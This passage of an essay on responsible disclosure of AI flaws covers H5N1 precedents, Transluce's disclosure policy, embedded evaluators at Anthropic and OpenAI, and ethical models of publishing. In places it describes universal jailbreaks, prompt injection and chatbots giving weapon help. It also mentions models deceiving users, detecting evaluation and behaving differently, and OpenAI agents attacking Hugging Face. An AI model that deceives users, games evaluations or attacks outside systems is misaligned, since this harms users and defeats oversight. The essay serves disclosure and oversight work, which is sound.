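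US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board could advise the journals but not overrule them. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, and recommended that the journals remove the information others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health didn't justify the risk of someone using the methods for a weapon. The board also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

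Supporters of full publication argued that the details were valuable to public health. The two teams were looking for genetic changes that let the virus spread between mammals, and *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that health agencies could use such markers in surveillance. An agency monitoring wild or farmed birds for dangerous changes had to know which ones to look for. The board accepted that some people had a legitimate need for the methods and did not intend to keep the details from them.

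In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers, which gave more detail on how easily the altered viruses spread. This time the board recommended publishing both in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

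The board reversed its recommendation partly because it had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, but also for a practical reason. Ken Berns, one of its members, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work". The board had recommended redaction before there was a good international system for sending the missing methods to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one.

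Nobody is known to have used either paper in an attack. This doesn't prove the board was right to change its mind, because a decision with a 1% chance of disaster would usually turn out fine. The first vote left the board free to reconsider when it learned more. If the journals had printed the methods in December and the revised papers had shown the viruses to be more dangerous than expected, nobody could have withdrawn the methods. When the possible harm is this large and the evidence is still changing, delaying publication by a few months is usually a less serious mistake than publishing too soon.

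The newspapers had an easier decision than the board. Health agencies in many countries could use the flu methods, so cutting them had a real downside. Hardly anyone needs the full text of a chatbot's attack plan except the chatbot's maker and a few specialists who can check how dangerous the plan is. A finder can send them the text privately, and the newspaper can leave it out without waiting for anyone to set up an international system.

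In the novice trial, Hong and colleagues faced a third version of the problem and dealt with much of it before the work began. They had participants produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself, so the paper could describe the tasks at length. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts then assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists Kuhn among the board's members. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the chatbots under test. The board had good reason to review the paper for dangerous detail, but a reviewer with a stake in the result should have no say over whether the findings are published.

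## Independent evaluators: disclosure rules written in advance

Most of the finders described so far decided how much to publish after finding a flaw, often during a dispute with the vendor. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tests how AI models behave, wrote its rules beforehand. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, published 27 August 2026) covers flaws it finds when evaluating AI systems.

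Because Transluce wrote its rules in advance, any vendor can look up its deadline before Transluce has found anything wrong with the vendor's product, whereas Mindgard apparently never gave Cursor a publication date. Outsiders can also check whether Transluce treats a company it works with more gently than the rest, though not very precisely, because Transluce says only what it will "generally" do and lists several reasons for exceptions.

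### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Transluce counts a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could use it to do concrete harm in the near term, and a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. Ordinary software bugs usually qualify. Transluce also counts a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

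Transluce calls most of the other problems it studies behavioural flaws. They include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, deception, extremism, the sexual grooming of minors, and evaluation awareness, where a model detects that someone is testing it and may behave differently. Some of these flaws are worse than most software bugs. Transluce handles them separately because the vendor often has no specific repair to make and an attacker often gains little from hearing about them.

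Prompt injection doesn't fit clearly into either group, and Transluce doesn't mention it. It is a security problem, but no vendor has a complete fix, so on a strict reading it fails the third condition. Transluce would then decide case by case whether to warn the vendor first, even though attackers could use the details immediately.

### The 60-day limit

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of that notice, less than the 90 days Project Zero now allows. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw, so a vendor that stops answering can't get an extension. If Mindgard had followed this rule, it would have published the Cursor flaw by 13 February 2026, five months earlier than it did.

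Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems might share the flaw, and the platforms that host those systems. Transluce doesn't specify how to count the 60 days when vendors hear at different times. If it discovers on day 50 that a second company's model has the same weakness, keeping the original date gives that company ten days, while restarting the 60 days leaves the first company's users uninformed for longer. Transluce could announce the flaw on the original date and hold back the working details until the second company has had its 60 days.

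### Flaws that nobody can fix

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix a vulnerability before the public learns of it. If nobody knows how to fix it, the deadline can't produce a fix, and a finder who waits for one may wait indefinitely.

Transluce sets no deadline for behavioural flaws. It instead considers whether a specific fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the vendor is likely to fix it during a reasonable period of advance notice, and whether secrecy during that period would help or harm the public. Suppose a chatbot tends to encourage users' delusions. This harm can continue without an attacker, and a psychiatrist who read about the flaw could immediately start asking patients about the chatbot. Keeping the flaw secret for two months would protect almost nobody unless the company used that time to retrain the model.

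A short delay can still be useful when no complete fix exists. A vendor that can't eliminate prompt injection can make its agent ask for confirmation before sending money, or switch off a risky feature. These measures take a predictable amount of time, so the finder can set a publication date that allows for them.

After that, buyers, regulators and researchers can use the finding even if there is no fix. A hospital choosing between two assistants can compare how often each agrees with a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, or decide to buy neither. A regulator can require a warning or an age limit. Researchers can test whether other models share the flaw and whether proposed remedies work. The problem is also more likely to be solved if people outside the company know about it. Most of these uses require failure rates and a description of the test, but not the most effective prompts.

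If attackers can use the flaw, publishing the working details does lasting harm, as publishing a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would. Keeping the whole finding secret wouldn't solve this, because the secret would have to last indefinitely and someone else would probably find the flaw. The finder can publish a description of the weakness soon, but may have good reason never to publish the working details of the attack.

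Transluce's three factors leave out an ordinary reason for advance notice, that the finder may be wrong. Mindgard had not tested the latest version of Cursor when it told the public there was no fix. Even when no repair is possible, a few days' notice lets a vendor point out that the finder tested an old model or misread a setting. Transluce could also state in each report how much notice it gave and why, so that readers could see whether it was using its discretion to favour particular companies.

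### Universal jailbreaks and the information-hazard exception

Transluce's policy defines security vulnerabilities as having a feasible fix and counts universal jailbreaks among them, but a vendor may be unable to fix a universal jailbreak permanently.

Whether sixty days is enough depends on what counts as a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak, but that researchers consistently find new ways around the safeguards. Both can be true because a vendor can block the reported technique without removing the weakness behind it. Sixty days may be plenty of time to block a technique, but publishing it could still help attackers, who could try variations on it or use it against another company's model.

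Transluce can avoid that result through its first exception, which covers information hazards, or true information that could cause harm if it spread. It may withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone produce biological or chemical weapons, or child sexual abuse material. It singles out open-weight models, since a patch can't reach existing copies. It may also give the vendor more detail than it gives the public.

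For the most dangerous jailbreaks, then, the exception matters more than the 60-day rule. It gives Transluce a lot of discretion where the consequences are greatest, and a separate rule for these jailbreaks would be clearer. On day 60, Transluce could announce that a universal jailbreak exists, what kinds of help it unlocks, and whether the vendor has blocked it. It could keep the prompt private until tests showed that the block also stopped variations of the prompt and that other vendors' models were safe too. The vendor would still face public pressure, and attackers would learn very little.

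### Test examples, hostile vendors and privacy

Transluce tries to give vendors specific, reproducible examples, but it may withhold some to test the fix. Suppose it has 100 prompts that make a chatbot manipulate users, and it gives the vendor 60. If an update stops all 60 but most of the other 40 still work, the vendor has probably blocked particular wordings without removing the chatbot's tendency to manipulate, much as Microsoft did with the picture prompts that Shane Jones reported.

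This check requires access to the updated system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with serious cyber jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the public had to rely on the company's statement.

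Under another exception, Transluce may publish without first warning a vendor that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy, and researchers shouldn't have to risk a lawsuit to give notice. But the vendor's users, who aren't responsible for its conduct, lose the protection of an early fix. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel at all, so the exception could affect many people.

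Transluce could often warn a hostile vendor safely through an intermediary such as CERT/CC. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that vendors let outside evaluators submit reports anonymously, but a vendor likely to sue probably won't build such a system. If neither route is available, Transluce can publish a warning that leaves out the attack.

The privacy exception lets Transluce remove sensitive personal information it finds during an evaluation. A transcript might include a real user's name or medical history, and readers can usually understand the flaw without those details.

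The remaining exception is for binding agreements. When Transluce accepts special access to a company's systems, it may sign a non-disclosure agreement that overrides the rest of its policy, including the 60-day limit. It promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows, so the effect of that promise depends on the terms the company has put in the contract.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

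Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting evaluators on these terms in autumn 2026. Stanford CRFM distinguishes between a company's own tests, contracted research, and research by people with no contract, with grey areas in between. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with its internal systems, are in one of those grey areas because they may take no money from the company but have agreed to its conditions.

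In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives independent evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Six people from METR now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal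 what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Narrow redactions would keep dangerous biological details secret just as well, without letting Anthropic block an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

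OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay is easy to defend while OpenAI repairs a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to defend for a report on sycophancy, so OpenAI should give a reason and an end date for each delay it requests.

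The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months.

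| Evaluator and company | Control over publication | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No company veto | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Needs the company's approval | Potentially the whole report | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo publishes two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
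| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

"Other non-public information" is a much broader category than Anthropic's, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce says that OpenAI may "request" redactions and that disagreements go to OpenAI's executives, then to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than leaving the decision to a project manager, but disputes are still settled within OpenAI's own governance.

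### What evaluators gain and give up

Embedded evaluators can study things that outsiders can't. At OpenAI, Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought (the text they produce while working through a problem) and transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs. An outsider testing ChatGPT might show that it sometimes deceives users, but could not learn whether OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem.

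In return, evaluators agree to limits on what they can publish before they know what they will find. The most serious limit is the ban on publishing results from internal-only models. The public can't use those models, so it needs warnings about them less than warnings about released products. But OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which shows that a company's internal use of AI can also harm outsiders. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could give its full findings to the safety committee but could not publish them.

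Apollo has also agreed not to publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

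The rules about whom Apollo may talk to make this worse. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors contacted by an employee who isn't on an approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before an engineer in Shane Jones's position could explain the problem. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, which could make their former colleagues more cautious.

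Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. That is a fair objection to the word "independent", and Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like", the standard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The reports can still be useful if readers can see where their limits are.

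METR has shown how evaluators can account for redactions. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed five redactions and assessed the reason given for each. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these was only commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved four companies, states more simply that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they can learn whether the redacted material was important.

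David Relman tested a chatbot under a confidentiality agreement that barred him from naming its maker. Every evaluator's contract should at least allow a general warning that names the company, gives the type and severity of the flaw, and states whether the company has fixed it. Evaluators can give this warning without revealing trade secrets or a working attack.

### What the AEF-1 standard requires

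Transluce will report the conditions of its OpenAI project using AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet Requirement 5.4, under which evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the company under evaluation must not control them organisationally or financially.

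The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter on 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The signatories wanted redactions to be time-limited and to protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. They also asked for the same access as senior employees doing similar work, direct communication with company boards, and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to these conditions, but OpenAI's terms for Transluce don't, because the ban on publishing results from internal-only models covers far more than those five interests.

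Adopting AEF-1 doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can publish freely either. SecureBio says that in every assessment it follows principles that expand on the standard, yet it still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors, but none about whether they recently left one of these companies or are discussing a job with one. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In a METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the checklist question was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's source is the assessment's own disclosures,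 so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required, but a less careful evaluator could have answered "No" without mentioning the job talks.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Disclosure is probably enough for a small investment, but it would not be enough if a rival could influence which of OpenAI's flaws became public.

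The forum could fix these gaps with a few more questions. Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that evaluators may be reluctant to publish bad news because they depend on companies for future access. Transluce plans a larger assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so OpenAI will still be deciding how much access to grant for it when Transluce writes its report on the pilot.

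## The moral arguments for and against publishing

Transluce set a rule in advance for when it would publish, but that rule needs a moral justification as much as a single decision does. The cases so far give some evidence of the effects of publishing.

| Case | Vendor's stance | Whether a fix was possible | What became public | Recorded harm or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Silent, then said customers shared responsibility | Yes, a simple one | The full cause and a harmless demonstration | Cursor fixed the flaw; no known attacks |
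| Model Context Protocol | Said the behaviour was intended | Partly, because each product also needed its own fix | The cause, with worked attacks on some unpatched products | More products fixed; official libraries unchanged |
| DALL-E 3 | Denied the bypass; Microsoft had the post deleted | Partly, by blocking particular prompts | A general warning, then harmless-looking prompts | Microsoft blocked several prompts within days of the second round |
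| Langflow | Cooperative; published the advisory itself | Yes, but the finished release came late | A description without exploit code | Attacks within about 20 hours |
| Windows | Said it had received no details beforehand | Yes | Working exploits | Attackers used at least three |
| Claude Fable 5 | Called the jailbreak minor | Anthropic could block the technique but not all jailbreaks | Almost nothing, until an outside reader revealed one phrase | All users lost access for nearly three weeks; Anthropic added a classifier |
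| Chatbots and biological weapons | Said the answers were not enough to cause harm | Companies could improve safeguards but not recall answers | Descriptions and short quotations | Google said its newest models would refuse one of the requests |

The last column records what happened, which doesn't show whether the finder chose well. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, distinguish judging an action by its actual results from judging it by its likely results. Only likely results can guide someone making a decision. Mindgard's decision to publish the Cursor flaw would have been just as reasonable, or unreasonable, if a criminal had used the flaw the next day.

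### A simple model of harm

Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so they would compare the harm from publishing with the harm from silence. Suppose a finder discovers a flaw that has no fix yet. If she stays silent, attackers who find it on their own carry out r attacks a week until the vendor fixes it after T0 weeks, for a total of r × T0 attacks.

If she publishes, more attackers know about the flaw, and they would carry out R attacks a week if users did nothing. But a share m of users protect themselves, and the vendor, now under pressure, produces a fix after T1 weeks. The total number of attacks is R × (1 − m) × T1.

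Suppose that without publication there is one attack a week and the vendor takes a year to fix the flaw, for a total of 52 attacks. Publication raises the rate to 20 a week, but half the users protect themselves, which cuts it to 10. The total is then 20 attacks if the vendor fixes the flaw in two weeks, but 100 if it takes ten. Publication is better only if the fix takes less than 5.2 weeks, so the decision depends on a guess about how fast the vendor can work under public pressure.

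When nobody can fix the flaw, users are exposed for equally long whether or not it is published, so publication lowers harm only if R × (1 − m) is below r. With the same attack rates, more than 95% of users would have to protect themselves, which hardly ever happens. A warning without the details could do better. If it raised the rate only from 1 to 1.5 and 40% of users acted on it, attacks would fall to 0.9 a week.

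The model fits some of the cases well. Cursor had an easily fixed flaw and no apparent plan to fix it, so T0 was long and T1 could be short. The timing of Abdelhamid Naceri's Windows exploits made T1 long, and his finished code made R high. For a chatbot's weapon instructions, m is zero and no fix ends the danger.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts every attack as equally bad. Attackers who know a secret flaw tend to save it for valuable targets, so one private attack on a hospital may do more damage than 20 crude ones on hobbyists' servers. The model also leaves out who gets hurt, and publication may reduce total harm while shifting more of it onto people without security teams.

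Attacks continue after the vendor releases a fix because many users install it late. The rate of secret attacks may also rise as more people find the flaw. The finder has to decide without knowing r or R, so a finder who wants to publish can easily choose numbers that support publishing.

The most important thing that weighing each case separately leaves out is the effect on later cases. A vendor that expects finders to publish may answer the next report sooner. Rule utilitarians count this effect because they judge a rule by its results across all the cases it covers. A 90-day disclosure deadline might do harm when a vendor needs 95 days, but still prevent harm overall because vendors know that finders will keep to it. Finders who grant an extension whenever it seems better in the individual case would gradually lose that benefit.

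### Evidence from before AI

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) of Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure how publication changes the rate of attacks. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and used records from 14 decoy machines on the internet to count attempts to exploit each one during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the vulnerabilities.

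To separate the effect of publication from general changes in attackers' activity, the study compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret. By this method, publishing a flaw before a patch existed added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between the flaws put the increase at 0.11. Both estimates are positive, but the first is nearly seven times the second. Almost all of the larger estimate comes from three of the eight comparisons, each with a standard error of about two attacks a day. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that publication increased attacks, but its estimates of the size of the increase are unreliable.

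The two methods even give opposite results for what happens to attacks when a vendor patches a flaw that is already public. The simple comparison showed 0.48 fewer attacks per machine per day after the patch, and the regression showed 0.17 more. A patch protects users who install it, but it also shows attackers what was wrong. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days when there was one. In 2026, attackers needed less than a day to attack Langflow.

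Arora and colleagues point out that decoys record attempts rather than damage, and probably attract too many crude attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and to more targets than more limited disclosure did, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. According to a Temple University course summary, apparently of the same study, the total number of attacks stayed the same but more of them came early. If that's right, publication mostly makes attacks happen sooner, which does more harm when users are still waiting for a fix.

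Publication can make up for this only if it gets the vendor to work faster. In a separate study with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, Arora and Telang concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. The 2016 Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* reanalysed their 2001–2003 data. It reports that patches took 35% longer when only the vendor knew about the flaw, or 63% longer in an updated model, with a much smaller difference for severe flaws.

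These percentages are doubtful. The models fit the data badly, and the printed results seem to contradict the blog's reading of them. In this type of analysis, a positive coefficient normally means the patch arrived sooner, and the coefficient for private disclosure is positive on average. Unless the variable is coded opposite to its description, the reanalysis suggests that private reports got faster patches. The recent cases are at least as informative. After months of internal complaints, Microsoft blocked prompts within two days of Shane Jones's letters to its board and the Federal Trade Commission.

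In theoretical work with Hao Xu, Arora and Telang concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication was best for society, and that a limited period of secrecy could push vendors to patch in time. Today's disclosure deadlines follow roughly the same reasoning.

### Rescorla's doubts

Rescorla (2004) asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* whether finding and publishing flaws did any measurable good. A flaw that nobody else knows about causes no attacks, so if the finder says nothing, the only danger is that attackers will find it too.

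Let p be the probability that attackers rediscover the flaw if it isn't published. Let Cpriv be the harm they do while only a few of them know about it, and Cpub the harm they do once everybody knows. Publishing leads to Cpub for certain. Staying silent leads to an expected harm of p × (Cpriv + Cpub), because attackers who rediscover the flaw use it secretly at first and then the news gets out. Publishing is better only if p × (Cpriv + Cpub) is greater than Cpub. If p is 10%, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as public ones. If p is 50%, they would only have to do more harm than public ones.

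Rescorla couldn't observe p directly, so he looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws. If a program has few flaws left, two people searching it are likely to find the same one, and the rate of new discoveries should fall as fewer flaws remain. He grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year each first appeared in a program. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the discovery rate. On the assumptions most favourable to finders, they would discover half of a program's flaws in about two and a half years. But the data were also consistent with no decline, in which case p would be tiny.

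Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people generally prefer a harm several years from now to the same harm today. Economists express this preference as a discount rate. Rescorla calculated that, at a rate of 3% a year, discovery by attackers would have to be at least 12% worse than publication to justify publishing immediately.

He assumed that the vendor releases a fix on the day of publication, so his doubts are more serious when a finder publishes without one. But he left out any pressure that publicity puts on vendors, because he knew of no good data on it. He also limited the argument to routine examples of known kinds of flaw, and excluded flaws that attackers were already using. Mindgard's discovery was routine in this sense, but prompt injection was a new kind of flaw when researchers first described it, and developers could hardly have designed around it without knowing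 about it.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Is finding security holes a good idea?* objected that Rescorla underestimated secret attacks because he pictured a small group breaking into machines by hand. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, could use an unknown flaw against the whole internet before anyone knew how to guard against it. This would make Cpriv, the harm done by attacks while a flaw is still secret, very large. AI agents that can run many attacks at once strengthen the objection.

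### How likely rediscovery is now

AI has also changed p. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, started a mailing-list discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, which would make keeping it secret pointless.

Greg Dahlman (2026) replied that it depends on the cost of the search. Many people could repeat a search that used a small free model on a home computer, but few could repeat one on which Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars in computing. A finder can apply this test because she usually knows what her search cost, even when she can't know who else is looking. Her estimate of how many people could repeat it will go out of date as models get cheaper, so it supports a short period of secrecy better than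 a long one.

Duplicate reports are even better evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued with ROI AI (2026), a company posting from its sales address. He suggested that several reports of the same flaw could be a signal to end the embargo and hurry the fix. ROI AI thought that making reports public put maintainers under time pressure and helped attackers. It was right about attackers, but secrecy also burdens maintainers. Stanley wrote that his projects were managing so many private reports that they were accidentally breaking embargoes, and that more people could help if a report was public. Dahlman doubted that dropping embargoes would speed things up, because urgent interruptions slow everyone down.

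So Rescorla's conclusion is now weakest for flaws that take little skill or money to find, but it remains a serious objection to publishing a flaw that took unusual skill or money to discover, if there is no sign that anyone is using it.

### The right to know

Deontologists judge an action by duties and rights, so they may consider it wrong even when it has the best results. Computer security researchers Kohno and Acar and moral philosopher Loh wrote dilemmas in which deontology and consequentialism lead to opposite conclusions.

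In one hypothetical case, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can fix the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but some patients who hear about the flaw will refuse the implant or have it removed. A consequentialist would keep quiet, since a warning can only do harm. A follower of Immanuel Kant would tell the patients, because they have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most would rather not know.

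The dilemma is so sharp because the risk of attack in the example is zero. Kohno and colleagues acknowledge that if publication led to attacks on more patients, a Kantian would have to consider those patients' rights too. The two theories therefore often agree more in real cases than in the example.

The right to know also covers less than finders sometimes claim. A patient deciding whether to keep an implant needs to know that a stranger nearby could interfere with it, how likely that is and what would happen, but not the radio commands involved. The right justifies a warning in almost every case, but justifies publishing the attack only where users need that detail to protect themselves, as Cursor's users did. A warning also does little to fulfil the right if nobody has reason to believe it, which is why Jones's first letter needed an independent check.

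Users' right to know should take priority when the main danger of a warning is that they will make a choice the finder considers foolish. Otherwise a vendor could justify withholding almost any warning by predicting that its customers would overreact. The right is weaker when the danger comes from attackers, because one user's wish to know every detail doesn't outweigh another's safety.

### What a finder owes the vendor

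A vendor accused of selling a dangerous product should have a few days to show that the finder is wrong. Any further delay is owed mainly to the product's users, as with Cursor. A vendor can also expect people it trusts with secrets, such as evaluators with access to unreleased models, to keep them. But it can't expect the same of an outsider who finds a defect by examining a product on public sale. A true report of a danger may embarrass the vendor, but it doesn't wrong it.

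Courts don't always agree. Kohno and colleagues describe a lawsuit that prevented researchers from publishing a paper at a security conference in 2013, and the paper did not appear until 2015.

Their dilemmas about disclosure start from a simple case in which, under both theories, the finder should notify the vendor first. In one variation, the vendor doesn't care about security and would respond to a private report by suing to stop publication, without starting a fix. Notice would then harm the users it is supposed to protect, so the finder has a good case for going public without it.

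In a harder version of the thought experiment, the company would sue the researchers but would also begin a repair at once. Notifying it would be best for users and worst for the researchers. In a further variation, the finder is a doctoral student who can't graduate until the case ends. Few people would say that she must sacrifice her career to give a careless company advance notice, but the risk to her career doesn't entitle her to put users in danger either. In practice, a researcher can often avoid this choice by reporting anonymously or through an intermediary such as CERT/CC.

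### Promises and embargoes

Finders often promise silence in exchange for a bounty, legal protection or early information. Another dilemma in Kohno and colleagues shows why such promises matter. An employee reviewing papers for a scientific conference finds one that describes a serious flaw in their company's product. All reviewers have promised to keep submissions confidential. A consequentialist would tell the company, because millions of users are at risk and the authors would lose little. A Kantian would keep the promise, because peer review couldn't exist if reviewers broke confidentiality whenever they thought it best.

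Anyone bound by a promise that has become dangerous should first ask to be released from it. The employee could ask the conference organisers to contact the authors, who could then notify the company themselves. A finder in a bounty programme can ask for release by telling the vendor in writing why users need a warning and when she intends to give one.

If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer, how much the promise still binds the finder depends on how she came to make it and what it was for. A promise that a company demands before it will accept a safety report has less force than one made in return for money or special access. A promise to keep quiet during a repair loses its purpose when the vendor decides not to repair anything. A finder who gives up her own right to speak also can't give up the users' claim to a warning, because they never agreed to the contract. She may well be bound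 to keep the details private for good, but it's much harder to see how the promise could bind her to hide a serious danger from the people who face it.

None of this excuses people who accept an embargo and break it for publicity. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, describes how staff at Semgrep, a security company, had prepared protections for customers under an embargo. Other companies then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue works for Semgrep and so has a grievance, but has supported full disclosure for decades.

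The argument against breaking embargoes is that they depend on trust. When companies break them, researchers stop including those companies in later ones. Some of the harm therefore falls on people who had nothing to do with the original flaw. If maintainers respond by telling fewer defenders in advance, or telling them later, the next patch will arrive before security teams are ready. A model that counts only attacks on the original flaw leaves out this harm.

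Space Rogue advises anyone who disagrees with an embargo to reject it and either negotiate another date or set their own deadline. This is also good advice for bounties, since a finder has far more freedom before accepting the terms. Space Rogue allows for breaking an embargo when attackers are already using the flaw, when the vendor is deliberately hiding a danger, or when the agreement has begun to harm users. The last exception is easy to abuse, because a company that wants publicity can also convince itself that users need to know immediately. Whoever breaks an embargo should be able to show evidence that outsiders can check, such as records of real attacks.

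An embargo can fail even if no one breaks it. In 2018, companies were preparing fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, when public speculation forced them to announce the flaws six days early. Once attackers can work out a flaw for themselves, secrecy mainly prevents users from learning about it.

### Responsibility for what attackers do

A finder who publishes an exploit can be partly to blame for the attacks that follow, even though the attackers choose to break into computers and deserve most of the blame. Similarly, someone who hands out copies of a neighbour's house key has done wrong even if it is a burglar who decides to use one.

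The finder's responsibility for attacks depends on how easily she could foresee them, how much her publication helped the attackers, and whether something less dangerous would have served her purpose. All three factors count against Naceri. Langflow's maintainers could also foresee attacks, but they had to tell users something about the vulnerability.

A finder who stays silent can also be partly responsible for harm if she knows about a danger and doesn't warn the people exposed to it. Consequentialists see no basic difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, but many deontologists think causing it is worse. On their view, the finder shouldn't publish the attack merely because the model predicts 50 attacks if she does and 52 if she doesn't. She would be helping to harm some people in order to spare others, and would need a much larger reduction in attacks to justify that.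 A general warning needs less justification because it helps attackers much less.

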